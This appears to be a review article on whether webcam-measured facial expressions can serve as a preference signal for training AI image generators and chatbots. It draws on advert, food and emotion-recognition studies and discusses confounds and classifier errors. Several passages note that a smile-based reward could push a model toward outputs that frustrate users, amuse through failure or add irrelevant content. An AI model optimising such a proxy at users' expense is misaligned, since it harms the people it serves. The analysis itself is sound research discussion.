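The same formula implies that the face becomes less useful as the image models improve. This facial signal would add little more than one percentage point to the accuracy of an image model that is already 75% accurate. All three models in the comparison date from 2023 or earlier.

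Accuracy was also higher on the pairs where the facial scores differed most, and on those pairs the facial score was clearly more accurate than the image models. When a person's face barely moves for either image, the two facial scores are almost equal, so a small measurement error can reverse their order. Adding the facial and image scores together already takes this into account, because a large facial difference can outweigh the image score and a small one has little effect. A developer could also use only the pairs with large facial differences, but these would come mostly from expressive people and striking images.

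Feng and colleagues report that the 2.84-point gain is statistically significant (p < .01), but they tested it as if the pairs were independent. Five images give ten overlapping pairs, all judged by the same 33 people, so the gain is less certain than the p-value suggests. Repeating the study with more participants would be more useful than getting a smaller p-value from the same group.

They also argue that moderate accuracy is enough for training. ImageReward predicted their participants' choices with only 60% accuracy, yet its developers had used it to improve Stable Diffusion, and people preferred the improved model's images about 59% of the time. This is encouraging, but ImageReward learned from deliberate judgements, so its errors may differ from those of a facial signal that rises when people laugh at a failure.

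### One viewer's reaction to a funny advert

Advertisers used webcams to measure reactions long before anyone thought of using those reactions to train image generators. In *Automatic measurement of ad preferences from facial responses gathered over the Internet* (2014), McDuff, El Kaliouby and colleagues filmed volunteers at home as they watched three Super Bowl adverts, for Doritos, Google and Volkswagen, that were all meant to be amusing. Viewers could then rate how much they liked the advert, on a scale from "not my thing" to "Heck ya! I loved it!" The researchers discarded a third of the recordings because the software tracked the face in fewer than 90% of frames.

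Their software measured only smiling. It divided each recording into 20 equal parts, took the strongest smile in each, and learned which patterns went with liking. To test it on new material, the researchers trained it on two adverts and had it classify viewers of the third.

The software classified 81% of viewers correctly. But 86% of the viewers in the analysis had liked the advert, so a program that always predicted "liked" would have scored higher. The software was particularly unreliable when it predicted dislike. Only 142 of the 378 viewers it put in that group had disliked the advert.

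The area under the curve (AUC) is a fairer measure because the imbalance doesn't inflate it. It is the chance that the software scores a randomly chosen viewer who liked the advert higher than a randomly chosen viewer who disliked it, so it is a kind of pair accuracy. The AUC here was .82, far above the 59% pair accuracy for generated images.

The task was easier, however. McDuff and colleagues left out everyone who had answered "Meh! It was ok", so the software only had to separate people with opposite opinions, whereas many pairs in FERGI are images that the same person ranked next to each other. Viewers also had much longer to react, because the adverts lasted between 30 and 62 seconds, compared with the five seconds allowed for each image in FERGI. The jokes came towards the end of the adverts, and smiling in the last quarter was most closely linked to liking. Viewers who smiled early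 and then stopped had often disliked the advert.

Improving the smile detector raised the AUC only from .80 to .82. Most of the remaining errors involved viewers who hardly smiled, or pairs of viewers who smiled similarly but gave opposite answers. Some people kept a still face throughout an advert and then reported that they loved it, and a better detector can't correct those errors because there was no smile to detect.

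### Averaging over seventy viewers

In a larger study by the same group, *Predicting Ad Liking and Purchase Intent*, McDuff, El Kaliouby and colleagues (2015) tried to predict how much an audience liked an advert on average, rather than each person's opinion. They recruited 1,223 people in France, Germany, the UK and the US, and each watched ten adverts out of a set of 170. An average of 72 people watched each advert and rated it from 1 to 5.

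Of the 3.7 million frames in which the software found a face, 82.8% showed none of the expressions it could detect. In 45% of the videos, it detected no expression at any point. But every advert got a clear reaction from at least one viewer, and averaging across viewers produced a curve of smiles and disgust that the software could use.

The researchers split the adverts into a better-liked half and a worse-liked half, and trained software to predict which half an advert was in from the averaged expressions. They again tested it on adverts left out of the training data.

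| Prediction | Face alone | Face, country and product type |
|---|---|---|
| Liking, all adverts | .779 | .840 |
| Liking, amusing adverts | .790 | .850 |
| Purchase intent, all adverts | .755 | .739 |
| Purchase intent, amusing adverts | .647 | .781 |

The figures are AUCs. The paper's summary gives .85 for liking and .78 for purchase intent, but these cover only the 75 or so amusing adverts and rely partly on the country and the type of product. McDuff and colleagues don't report how well country and product type predict liking without the face. People may simply like adverts for pet food more than adverts for instant rice, in which case some of the .85 doesn't come from facial expressions. The .779 is the better estimate of how well faces predict preference at this level.

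The purchase-intent scores look noisy. Adding information about the advert slightly lowered the score for the full set of adverts but raised it a lot for the amusing ones. That test had only 74 amusing adverts, so an AUC of .65 has a margin of error of roughly ±.13, and we can't conclude much from these differences.

Because random errors average out, faces can predict an audience's opinion even when nearly half of the individual recordings contain nothing useful. An advertiser can use the average to choose which of two films to broadcast, and a developer could use it to find which of two versions of a chatbot gets warmer reactions from thousands of users. But the average doesn't show which of two answers a particular user preferred. In FERGI, as in most use of chatbots and image generators, only one person sees each output, so there is no audience to average over. A reward model can pool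 reactions to similar outputs, but then it learns general taste and loses the personal reactions that were the reason for adding faces.

The study's results also depend heavily on how preference is defined. The researchers asked people before and after the adverts how likely they were to buy each brand, and used the difference to measure the change in purchase intent. Across the adverts, this change had almost no correlation with liking (.07). In the adverts that the software correctly identified as raising purchase intent, the brand appeared just before the biggest smiles. Smiles at other moments may have helped viewers enjoy the advert without making them want the product.

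### What faces add to people's own answers

*Automatic facial coding predicts self-report of emotion, advertisement and brand effects* (Höfling and Alpers, 2023) tested whether facial expressions add any information beyond people's own descriptions of their feelings. The study analysed laboratory recordings of 219 people, excluding another 38 whose faces the software could not track properly. Each person watched eight award-winning commercials from a set of 64 and rated how much joy they felt and how much they liked each advert. Like the 2015 study, it also measured changes in each person's attitude to the brand.

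The table shows how much of the variation in people's ratings the statistical models explained. All of the models also included the viewer's gender and which advert they watched, so the figures for facial expressions are higher than they would be for facial expressions alone.

| Outcome | Facial movements | People's other ratings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking of the advert | 25% | 44.5% | 45.5–45.7% |
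| Change in liking of the brand | 6% | 14.1% | 14.2–14.6% |
| Change in purchase intent | 3–6% | 26.2% | 26.3–27.5% |

For liking of the advert, the "other rating" was joy, and adding twelve facial movements to it explained about one more percentage point of the variation. Höfling and Alpers conclude that faces have value beyond self-report, because smiling and frowning remained statistically significant in the combined model. The improvement is probably real but very small. By the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes a model for every term it adds, the combined models were worse than the ratings alone for all three outcomes, and by much more than the ten points the researchers count as a large change. Most of the twelve movements contributed nothing, so a simpler model with only the lip corners and the brow might have done better.

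The comparison also puts facial reactions at a disadvantage. People rated their joy and their liking within moments of each other on the same kind of scale, so someone who tends to give high marks would give them for both. A developer who can ask users about joy could also just ask which answer they liked. Facial feedback is meant for situations where nobody answers questions, so the more useful comparison is the one in FERGI, between facial reactions and software that already has the prompt and the output.

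Höfling and Alpers also averaged the ratings and expressions for each advert across about 27 viewers. Pulled-up lip corners correlated with joy at about .7, which by the conversion formula is enough to pick the more joyful of two adverts about 75% of the time. The correlation with liking was only .28 for average smiling and .39 for the biggest smile, enough to pick the better-liked advert about 59% and 63% of the time. The correlation with purchase intent was about .05.

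Random error is unlikely to explain why smiles track joy so much better than liking, because averaging has already removed much of it here. A better explanation is systematic error, meaning that some kinds of advert change how much people smile without a matching change in how much they like them. Viewers smiled more at surprising adverts (.49) but didn't like them any better (−.06). They smiled less at sad ones (−.46), though they liked these at least as much as the rest. A system trained on smiles would therefore learn to make surprising adverts and avoid sad ones.

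### Food and drink

Facial expressions predict liking less well for food. *Reviewing Physiological Measures of Implicit Consumer Response to Food* (Viadel, Laguna and Tarrega, 2026) covers 132 studies of the body's and brain's responses to food, some of which recorded facial expressions. It reports no relationship between expressions and liking for yoghurt drinks, fruit drinks, or beers made with different kinds of fermentation. A few studies of juices, other drinks, chewing gums and odours found a weak link, which involved negative expressions.

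Smells seem to give the clearest reactions. In one study, the smell of fish produced more disgust and anger than the smell of orange. But pleasant smells don't reliably make people look pleased. In another study, the smells of chocolate, orange, apple and cucumber were associated with fewer signs of disgust, fear and sadness, but also of happiness. Looking at food produces little reaction. People's expressions did not differ between four packages of fish burgers, or between foods with more or less fat and sugar.

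Viadel and colleagues suggest that food rarely provokes a feeling strong enough to show, and that people may control their expressions in front of researchers. Eating also moves the same muscles as smiling and frowning, so reactions are hard to tell apart from chewing.

The review describes individual findings without pooling them into an average effect, so "no relationship" may sometimes mean that a study was too small to detect a weak one. A study would need more than 1,200 observations to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .08, like the one between smiling and ratings in FERGI. Still, these results give little support for choosing between two similar drinks by filming a tasting panel.

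### Why some predictions work better

We can put the main results on the same scale, provided we remember that the pairs differ in difficulty.

| Study | What the face had to pick out | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The image that one person ranked higher, out of two from the same prompt | 59% |
| Höfling and Alpers | The advert that about 27 viewers liked more on average, from lip corners alone | 59–63% |
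| McDuff and colleagues, 2015 | An advert from the better-liked half, with about 72 viewers each | 78% |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2014 | A viewer who liked a funny advert, against one who disliked it | 82% |

Accuracy is highest where the gap in liking is widest, and the 2014 study widened that gap by removing everyone whose liking fell in the middle. Outputs for the same prompt usually differ much less in how much people like them, so FERGI's 59% is the most relevant figure in the table for training. Even that may be too high for current systems, because Stable Diffusion v1.4 often produced malformed bodies and ignored parts of the prompt, which gave people clear reasons to frown.

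Humour matters less to these predictions than laboratory research on amusement might suggest. In the 2015 study, facial reactions predicted liking about equally well for amusing adverts (.790) and for all adverts together (.779). Humour makes people smile, which gives the software more to measure, but people can laugh at a joke and still think little of the advert. Humour may therefore strengthen the link between amusement and smiling without strengthening the link between smiling and liking.

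Dislike seems easier to detect from facial reactions than liking when items can have obvious flaws. In FERGI, frowning was linked to ratings about twice as strongly as smiling was, and the food studies found few links between expressions and liking, which involved negative expressions. Few of the award-winning commercials were probably bad, and for these the biggest frown and the biggest smile correlated equally strongly with liking (−.39 and .39). People frown at a mangled hand in a picture or a bad smell, but they may not react visibly to a satisfactory picture. Facial reactions are therefore more promising for warning developers that an output has failed than for ranking several good ones.

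## What moves a viewer's face besides liking

In FERGI, frowns were the best facial clue to a disliked image, and smiles were a weaker clue to a liked one. Both movements also have causes unrelated to preference. Some come from the item itself, so they raise or lower the score of certain kinds of content for nearly every viewer. Others come from the viewer or the situation and bias the results only when they coincide with particular content.

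### Concentration and confusion

A lowered brow (AU4) can be a sign of mental effort as well as dislike. In a pilot for their sketch study, Jaques and colleagues had seven people rate sketches and found that looks of concentration correlated with lower ratings (r = −.58), probably because the viewers were struggling to make out what the worse sketches showed. A system that penalized frowning at written answers could favour an easy wrong answer over a demanding correct one. This error is systematic, because hard material makes many readers frown.

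Confusion is more ambiguous, because a viewer may frown at a hard question or at a badly written answer, and only the second frown reflects a flaw in the answer. Developers can control for the question's difficulty by comparing only answers to the same question. But an answer that explains the hard part still takes more effort to read than one that leaves it out, so it may cause more frowning.

### Smiles of frustration

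For *Acted vs. natural frustration and delight*, Hoque and Picard (2011) filmed 27 MIT graduate students filling in a web form designed to frustrate them. The students were told they were testing the form. A large timer counted the seconds, and a message falsely claimed that 94.5% of earlier participants had finished within two minutes. The form rejected the date for not matching a format it had never specified, then rejected the personal description for being under 500 characters. Copying was disabled, so participants could not paste their earlier answers. After the third attempt, they had to solve several almost illegible CAPTCHAs. The form then asked them to look into the camera and explain why they had been slower than most people.

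A separate group of 15 office employees described a frustrating experience from memory and were encouraged to show the frustration in their faces and voices. About 90% of them did not smile, while about 90% of the students who had just struggled with the form smiled even though they reported strong frustration.

The difference matters for classifiers trained on acted expressions. Hoque and Picard trained five types of classifier to sort clips into frustration, delight and neutral, using both face and voice. Average accuracy was 82% on the acted clips and 42% on the natural ones. Always answering "neutral" would have scored 38% on the natural clips.

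The researchers suggest that the students were being polite, coping with a bad situation, or expressing their exasperation to an imagined listener. The 90% figure comes from people talking to a camera, which is a lot like talking to a person, so it probably overstates how often users smile at an unhelpful answer on a screen. But some students also smiled while silently filling in the form. In *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*, Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012) compared 20 of these smiles with 14 from when the students watched a video of a laughing baby.

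Ten people watched the 34 clips without sound and correctly labelled 84% of the delighted smiles, but only 54% of the frustrated ones. The best classifier, which analysed how each smile changed from second to second, was right 92% of the time. Delighted smiles were stronger on average (76 against 47 on a 100-point scale) and lasted nearly twice as long (13.8 seconds against 7.5). A system that measured the strength and length of smiles would therefore make fewer mistakes than one that only counted them.

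The 92% is probably too high for new users. The researchers tested the classifier on one clip at a time, so it could have trained on another clip of the same person, and they acknowledge that such tests can give optimistic results. They also padded the shorter clips with zeros, which let the classifier use the length of the smile. That length may depend on the activity as well as the feeling, since people can smile for longer while watching a video than while typing.

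Counting only "genuine" (Duchenne) smiles doesn't solve the problem either. Hoque and colleagues cite earlier research in which preschool children made more Duchenne smiles after failing at a task than after succeeding. Frustrated smiles are a systematic error because bad outputs cause them, so a reward based on smiling can reward a system for frustrating its users.

### Smiling in company

In *Social and emotional messages of smiling*, Kraut and Johnston (1979) watched people in public places. Over 1,793 balls at a bowling alley, bowlers often smiled when looking at or talking to others, but not necessarily after a strike or a spare. In a second study of 166 balls, bowlers rarely smiled while facing the pins but often did when facing their friends. Pedestrians smiled much more when talking, but only slightly more in nice weather than in unpleasant weather. Hockey fans were a partial exception,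 because they smiled after events that favoured their team as well as when socializing.

Fridlund (1991), in *Sociality of Solitary Smiling*, showed that the company can be imaginary. He placed electrodes over the smiling muscles of 64 students, who watched 13 minutes of babies, animals and a comedy sketch. Each of the four conditions had 16 people:

| Condition | Activity in the smiling muscles | Average happiness (0–100) |
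|---|---|---|
| Came alone, watched alone | 1.26 | 58.1 |
| Watched alone, believing a friend was taking a test nearby | 1.30 | 60.8 |
| Watched alone, believing a friend was watching the same tape in another room | 1.44 | 53.6 |
| Watched with a friend | 1.45 | 65.4 |

The muscle figures average the two sides of the face and are on a logarithmic scale, so the increase from 1.26 to 1.44 means that muscle activity was about 50% higher. People who only imagined a friend also watching smiled as much as those who had a friend beside them. The group that imagined a friend had the lowest average happiness of the four, but the differences in happiness were small enough to be due to chance.

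Each viewer gave one happiness rating for the whole tape, so the experiment is a poor test of whether smiles follow enjoyment from moment to moment. It is much better evidence that company changes how much people smile without making them noticeably happier. Company can also change what people feel without noticeably changing their expressions. In *Putting the Social in Emotions*, people watched recordings of themselves singing. An audience warmed their cheeks and made older children and adults report more embarrassment, but it did not significantly change visible expressions of embarrassment or pride.

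Watching with someone else seems to affect smiles more than frowns. *Impact of social context on human facial and gestural emotion expressions* (Heesen, Szenteczki and colleagues, 2024) reports on 80 people filmed by webcam as they watched amusing, frightening and neutral film scenes, either alone or with someone they knew. Having someone there did not clearly increase facial movement overall, but it increased several mouth and cheek movements, including smiling. Brow movements changed little. Some of the extra mouth movement may have been talking, but the result still gives developers a reason to trust frowns more than smiles when they don't know who else is in the room.

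If users are equally likely to be with other people whichever output they see, the presence of others adds random error. The error becomes systematic when people use one product in company more often than another. A party game will draw more smiles than a tax assistant, even if people value both equally.

Animals on screen can also act as company for someone watching alone. Fridlund recounts an earlier experiment in which people sat alone and watched a monkey playing, a dog playing with a flower, and an ocean scene. They reported equal happiness for all three, but smiled a lot at the animals and hardly at all at the ocean. The published report of that experiment left out the ocean results, so this evidence should be treated with some caution. If it is right, an image generator trained on smiles would learn to add animals to its landscapes.

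### Copied smiles and funny failures

People also smile back at smiling faces. In *The effect of being watched on facial EMG and autonomic activity*, Hietanen, Kylliäinen and Peltola (2019) measured activity in the smiling muscles of 44 people while a live model smiled at them or kept a neutral face. Their muscles responded to the model's smile about equally whether or not they believed the model could see them. This suggests that a user could copy a smile even when they believe nobody can see them.

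Other evidence suggests that an audience does strengthen copying. *Social signalling as a framework for second-person neuroscience* (Cañigueral, Krishnan-Barman and Hamilton, 2022) reviews research in which people winced more at an experimenter's minor injury if the experimenter was making eye contact with them. A picture may therefore provoke less copying than a live person. Even weak copying would cause a systematic error, because viewers in general would smile more at pictures with smiling faces, regardless of whether they liked them. After training on viewers' reactions, the generator in the sketch study drew cats with larger, smiling faces. The viewers' smiles alone can't show whether they liked those cats more or simply smiled back at them.

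Viewers also laugh at failures, as they did at some of the worst images in FERGI and at the scribble in the sketch study. Their amusement is real, so a test that separates sincere smiles from polite ones would not filter out these smiles. Some mistakes, such as a hand growing out of a forehead, are likely to amuse many people, so this error is systematic too. However, viewers may stop smiling after seeing the same kind of mistake repeatedly.

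### Knowing about the camera

In the sketch study, viewers' smiles at the idea of an AI that draws raise the scores of all the early sketches and fade as the novelty wears off. Viewers' smiles at their own webcam image add random noise if they glance at themselves at arbitrary moments. But if they look at themselves more when a sketch bores them, the boring sketches will score too high. Developers can avoid this problem by hiding the video feed.

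People can feel awkward in front of a camera even when they can't see themselves. In pilot tests, Hoque and Picard found that people often laughed with embarrassment the first time they had to speak to it. So the researchers asked two opening questions and discarded the recordings of the first answer. They warn that this "first expression" effect can outweigh whatever emotion an experiment is meant to produce.

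The effect of the camera varies a lot between studies. *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research*, a systematic review, reports that 48% of participants noticed the camera and 15% changed their behaviour because of it. Only two publications reported both. Among people who noticed the camera, 80% changed their behaviour in the study that relied on subjective reports, compared with 9.8% in the one that used objective measures. According to the review, people react most when they know what the researchers are measuring, as in studies of hand hygiene.

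Researchers who study faces often deal with this by hiding their purpose. Fridlund told participants that the electrodes on their faces were picking up brain waves. The *Padova Emotional Dataset of Facial Expressions (PEDFE)* left people alone in a room and told them their task was to rate videos. Cui and colleagues said only that they were recording reactions "for research purposes". A company that asks its users for informed consent has to tell them what the camera is for, which is the information most likely to change how they behave.

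Some users will hold back their expressions and others will exaggerate them. If a user holds back equally with everything, the signal is weaker but doesn't favour any output. But people probably hold back more when they're embarrassed to find something funny, such as a crude joke, and this would systematically lower the score of that kind of output. Users who know that a system adapts to their faces can also mislead it on purpose. Cui and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot moving through busy corridors, where one person's manipulation could cause problems for everyone else.

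### Fatigue, boredom and habituation

Viewers' expressions also change over a session. In the sketch study, the more sketches a person had already seen, the more sadness the software detected (r = .248) and the less concentration (r = −.158). These correlations are comparable in size to the preference signal a developer hopes to find. Choosing the sadder of two expressions would identify the later sketch about 58% of the time, slightly more often than choosing the weaker frown identifies the preferred image in FERGI.

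The sketch study doesn't show why expressions drifted, and there are at least three possible reasons:

- **Fatigue:** a tired person's face may go slack, which software could mistake for sadness.
- **Boredom:** the viewer loses interest in the task. This can be a fair judgement of the outputs if they have become repetitive.
- **Habituation:** reactions to the same kind of thing weaken with repetition, so a later item gets a smaller smile than it would have got earlier.

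Drift distorts comparisons most when everyone sees the items in the same order. Suppose viewers like drawings A and B equally, but their smile scores fall by 0.1 points with each drawing they see. If A always comes third and B always comes eighth, A will score 0.5 points higher on average. Adding viewers makes this false preference look more certain. If half the viewers instead see B third and A eighth, each drawing gets the 0.5-point advantage equally often, and the averages are equal.

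Showing items in random order turns most of the drift into random error, but some reactions carry over from one item to the next. In Hoque and Picard's experiment, the form frustrated two students so much that they were reluctant to share a funny memory afterwards. Similarly, someone who has just seen a terrible image may still be frowning when the next one appears, or may be unusually pleased with a mediocre one.

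Developers of real products often can't choose the order in which users see replies or model versions. If users smiled at the old model partly because it was new to them, a better model released later could get fewer smiles. A developer can avoid this by giving the two versions to different users at random during the same period. Random assignment doesn't help within a conversation, where someone who has received nine good answers may come to expect them and not react to the tenth. Cui and colleagues list changing expectations among the influences their model leaves out.

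### Differences between people

People differ in their resting faces and in how much their faces move. Hoque and Picard found that a few students smiled clearly more strongly when delighted than when frustrated, while one smiled about the same in both cases. The clear differences disappeared when the researchers averaged all the students. Cui and colleagues expect that a system trained on one person's reactions would interpret that person better than one trained on everybody's, though it would need enough recordings of each user.

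Culture affects facial expressions partly through display rules, which are social norms about which feelings to show and to whom. Heesen and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people talked about their own experiences, either alone or in company. In company, they showed more positive expressions when describing good experiences, but fewer negative expressions when describing bad ones. Users who have learned not to show displeasure will look more satisfied than they are. Because display rules differ between cultures, a company that compares its French and Japanese chatbots by their users' faces may be measuring those rules instead of satisfaction.

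Some medical conditions and treatments also change how the face moves. Parkinson's disease can make a face less mobile, a stroke or Bell's palsy can weaken one side of it, and cosmetic botulinum toxin injections can prevent someone from lowering their brow. A system that relied on frowns would hardly ever detect dislike in people who have had these injections.

Even if the same mix of people sees every output, expressive viewers produce the largest scores, so a model trained on the raw totals would mostly learn what those viewers like.

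### Subtracting a baseline and rescaling

Subtracting a baseline, such as a person's resting or average expression, corrects for only some of these differences. Per-person normalization also divides the result by the usual size of that person's reactions.

In this invented example, Ana's resting face looks like a slight smile, and she reacts strongly. Ben's resting face is straight, and he reacts weakly. Both like picture A and dislike B and C, but C fails in a funny way.

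| | Resting | A: liked | B: disliked | C: disliked but funny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, raw smile score | 30 | 50 | 38 | 62 |
| Ben, raw smile score | 5 | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| Ana, minus resting score | 0 | 20 | 8 | 32 |
| Ben, minus resting score | 0 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Ana, divided by her average reaction (20) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Ben, divided by his average reaction (5) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

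In the raw scores, Ana smiles more at a picture she dislikes (38) than Ben does at one he likes (10). Subtraction removes the difference in resting faces, but Ana's score for the disliked picture (8) is still higher than Ben's for the liked one (5). Division removes the difference in expressiveness, and the two viewers' scores now match. However, both viewers' highest score is still for the funny failure. The corrections don't remove that smile because the item itself causes it, and the same is true of copied smiles, frustrated smiles and frowns of concentration.

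Subtracting the same number from all of a person's scores, or dividing them all by the same number, never changes which of two pictures scored higher for that person, so these corrections help only when a developer compares or combines scores from different people. A fixed baseline also can't correct for drift.

Taking a fresh baseline before each item can remove slow changes in the resting face, such as those caused by fatigue, but it does not restore reactions that have shrunk through habituation. If a viewer is still smiling at the previous picture when the software takes the baseline, the next picture will seem to have made them less happy. Subtracting the baseline also adds noise, because the baseline reading is itself noisy. When the two readings are equally noisy and their errors are unrelated, the difference is about 1.4 times as noisy as a single reading. FERGI's baseline covered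 only a tenth of a second, or about three frames of ordinary video. A longer baseline would be steadier but more likely to include the end of the previous reaction.

Normalization can also remove real information. If one user enjoys nearly everything and another enjoys almost nothing, subtracting each person's average makes them look equally satisfied. For people who hardly react, dividing by the size of their reactions makes a twitch or a small tracking error look like a strong opinion. A developer can limit this by setting a minimum divisor, but this gives people with still faces less influence on the trained model.

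## What cameras and expression classifiers get wrong

Rescaling a person's scores helps only if the software has measured their face correctly. Its accuracy depends on the muscle being measured, the lighting, the angle of the head and the person. Some errors systematically favour certain users or certain content.

### From video to a number

Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues (2020), in *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers*, describe three steps that expression classifiers generally follow. They find a face and track it, locate landmarks such as the corners of the mouth, and convert the pattern into an emotion label or a number. The software that Feng and colleagues built for FERGI shows this in more detail:

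1. A detector finds the largest face in each frame and crops the picture around it.
2. A second program locates the landmarks and aligns the face, so that the eyes and mouth are always in roughly the same place.
3. The software increases the contrast and resizes the face to 112 × 112 pixels.
4. A neural network estimates the intensity of 12 action units from 0 to 5.

An early mistake affects every later step. If a friend leans in closer to the camera than the viewer, the software picks the friend's face because it is the largest, and scores the wrong person. A sharper camera would add little, because the software resizes the face to 112 pixels wide and discards any finer detail. A face that size takes up less than a fifth of the width of an ordinary 640-pixel webcam picture.

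Feng and colleagues trained the network mainly on DISFA, a collection of about 130,000 video frames that an expert coded by hand. The frames come from only 27 people, about 4,800 frames each, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

### Where the labels come from

A classifier learns from labelled examples, and researchers score it by how often it reproduces the labels. In one of the two databases that Dupré and colleagues used, a psychologist asked 78 people to act out six emotions, so a clip is labelled "anger" because the person was asked to act angry. In the other, students watched film and television scenes, and the database's creators picked out the students' reactions and labelled them by their own judgement.

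A classifier's accuracy on the students' clips measures how often its output matches the creators' impressions of the students, who may have felt something else. If a student laughed out of embarrassment and the creators labelled the clip "happiness", then "happiness" counts as the correct answer.

Some software makes this explicit. Krumhuber, Küster and colleagues (2020), in *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions*, explain how to read the output of FACET, a commercial program. For each emotion it gives an evidence score e, which converts into a probability:

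P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−e))

A FACET score of 0 means a 50% probability that an expert would recognise the expression as, say, happiness, and a score of 1 means 91%. This is not the probability that the person is happy. Even a perfect version of FACET would not measure whether people smile when they are pleased.

Newer training methods have the same problem. In *Facial-R1*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model, which takes in images and answers in text, partly on explanations the model wrote itself. They kept an explanation only if its action units and emotion matched the labels in existing datasets. This gave them 17,737 training examples, but no new information about what the people in the pictures felt.

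### Accuracy on natural faces

Consumer researchers were already using these programs widely, but *Opportunities and Challenges for Using Automatic Human Affect Analysis in Consumer Research* pointed out that hardly anyone had compared them with each other. Dupré and colleagues tested eight of them on 937 clips. The programs identified the expected emotion 48% to 62% of the time, compared with 72% for 14 human observers, and most did worse on spontaneous expressions than on posed ones. Happiness was the expected emotion in 196 of the 470 spontaneous clips, so a program that labeled every clip "happiness" would have scored 42% on them.

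FACET, the most accurate of the eight classifiers, did as well as people in the study by Krumhuber and colleagues, scoring 65.4% to the human observers' 65.1% on 162 clips from 14 databases. It also tended to make the same mistakes, such as confusing fear with surprise, as we would expect from software that learned from people's labels.

Clips in such databases usually show a recognisable emotion. Dupré and colleagues cite an earlier test of FACET's predecessor in which accuracy fell from 89% on intense, stereotypical expressions to 21% on subtle ones, while human observers' accuracy fell only from 88% to 79%. The 21% is probably the most relevant of these older figures for AI training, because reactions to a chatbot or a generated picture are often slight.

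Classifiers have improved since then, though most of the recent tests use photographs. Wu and colleagues compare their own model with specialised classifiers and with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that newer ones have replaced.

| Set of photographs | Best result | GPT-4o without extra training |
|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB | 93.4% | 62.7% |
| FER2013 | 69.8% | 61.1% |
| AffectNet | 68.6% | 48.9% |
| FABA-Instruct | 67.8% | 64.2% |

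The best results range from 68% to 93%, so an accuracy figure means little unless we know which set of photographs it refers to. We can't measure progress by comparing these results with Dupré's 62%, because the older test used video and different categories. A perfect score isn't always possible either. If 70% of people would call a face "sad" and 30% would call it "tired", the best single answer agrees with a randomly chosen person only 70% of the time.

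This makes human agreement the natural standard, but whether current vision-language models meet it is disputed. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) starts from the premise that they perform poorly. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that extracting a label from a model's written answer understates its ability, and that testing these models differently can move them from below the level of agreement between experts to above it. If so, some of the reported weakness comes from the method of testing.

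*Chehre* (2026) addresses disagreement between observers more directly. Its 2,111 videos come with ratings from many people, and one of its tests asks a model the same question several times and compares the spread of its answers with the spread of human answers. A spread of ratings suits preference learning better than a single label, because a face that looks amused to half of observers and embarrassed to the other half should count as weak evidence of liking.

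A vision-language model can also explain its answer, such as by citing a lowered brow. Wu and colleagues warn that these explanations can be plausible but wrong, and can even contradict the model's final label. Developers therefore shouldn't treat a convincing explanation as a check on the label.

### Some muscles are easier to read than others

Feng and colleagues used action units instead of emotion labels. To test their software, they compared it with the expert's coding of DISFA using an intraclass correlation (ICC). For two raters, here the software and the expert, the version they used is

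ICC = (F − E) / (F + E)

where F measures how much the frames differ from one another and E measures how much the two raters disagree about the same frame. An ICC of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means no consistent agreement. A constant gap between them doesn't count as disagreement. This suits FERGI, which uses changes in a person's expression rather than its absolute level.

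Average error would be a misleading alternative because most movements are absent from most frames, so software can score well by nearly always outputting zero. One rival program's average error for the raised upper eyelid (AU5) was only .03 points, but its ICC was .06.

The FERGI software averaged .59 over its 12 action units, with large differences between them. The last column shows what would happen to a true correlation of .20 between a movement and liking.

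| Movement | ICC | Correlation with liking after software error |
|---|---|---|
| Lips parted (AU25) | .93 | .19 |
| Lip corners pulled up (AU12) | .84 | .17 |
| Brow lowered (AU4) | .75 | .15 |
| Nose wrinkled (AU9) | .57 | .11 |
| Outer brow raised (AU2) | .45 | .09 |
| Lips stretched (AU20) | .24 | .05 |

The last column is the true correlation multiplied by the ICC, which is a fair approximation if the expert's codes are correct and the software's errors are unrelated to liking. With a correlation of .20, a developer could identify the preferred picture in a pair about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% for a correlation of .05. The developer would need roughly 12 times as many recordings to learn as much from stretched lips as from smiles.

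A network that turns these numbers into a preference score will therefore rely on the movements that the software detects well, even if other movements reflect preference better. Someone who shows displeasure mainly by stretching their lips would have little influence on the score.

We can correct FERGI's results for the software's errors by dividing each measured correlation by the ICC for that expression. This changes the frown's correlation with ratings from −.18 to about −.24 and the smile's from .08 to about .10. The software measures smiles more accurately than frowns, so its errors can't explain why frowns predicted ratings better. The correlation for the raised outer brow goes from .09 to .20, which suggests that it may be more informative than it appeared. These corrections are rough, and probably too small, because the ICCs come from DISFA rather than from webcam recordings that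 participants made at home.

Recent software also detects some facial movements better than others. Wu and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of real movements that the software finds. On the DISFA dataset, their model scored 91% for parted lips, 84% for smiles and 79% for lowered brows, but only 62% for raised outer brows. GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model, scored higher for lowered brows (57%) than for smiles (24%). Replacing one classifier with another can therefore change which expressions count most toward the reward, even if the reward formula stays the same.

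### Light, angle and picture quality

The FERGI software was trained almost entirely on unobstructed faces looking straight ahead. Feng and colleagues describe other angles and covered faces as a continuing problem for expression recognition in general. In each frame, they measured how far each eye appeared to be from its side of the face, and discarded the frame if one distance was more than about 2.3 times the other. A similar rule, based on the distance between the eyes and the nostrils, removed frames in which the viewer looked too far up or down.

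They also dropped frames in which the detector was less than 90% confident it had found a face, which usually means something is covering the face. But a detector can find a face with high confidence and still miss part of the expression. Thick glasses can hide a lowered brow, reflections can hide the eyelids, and a hand on the chin can cover a corner of the mouth.

Cameras recording at low frame rates can miss brief movements. An expression that lasts 0.3 seconds fills nine frames at 30 frames per second, but only one or two at 5 frames per second. Converting a recording to 30 frames per second afterwards, as Feng and colleagues did with all their videos, doesn't bring back movements the camera missed. Heavy compression blurs fine detail, so it probably affects nose wrinkles more than a wide smile.

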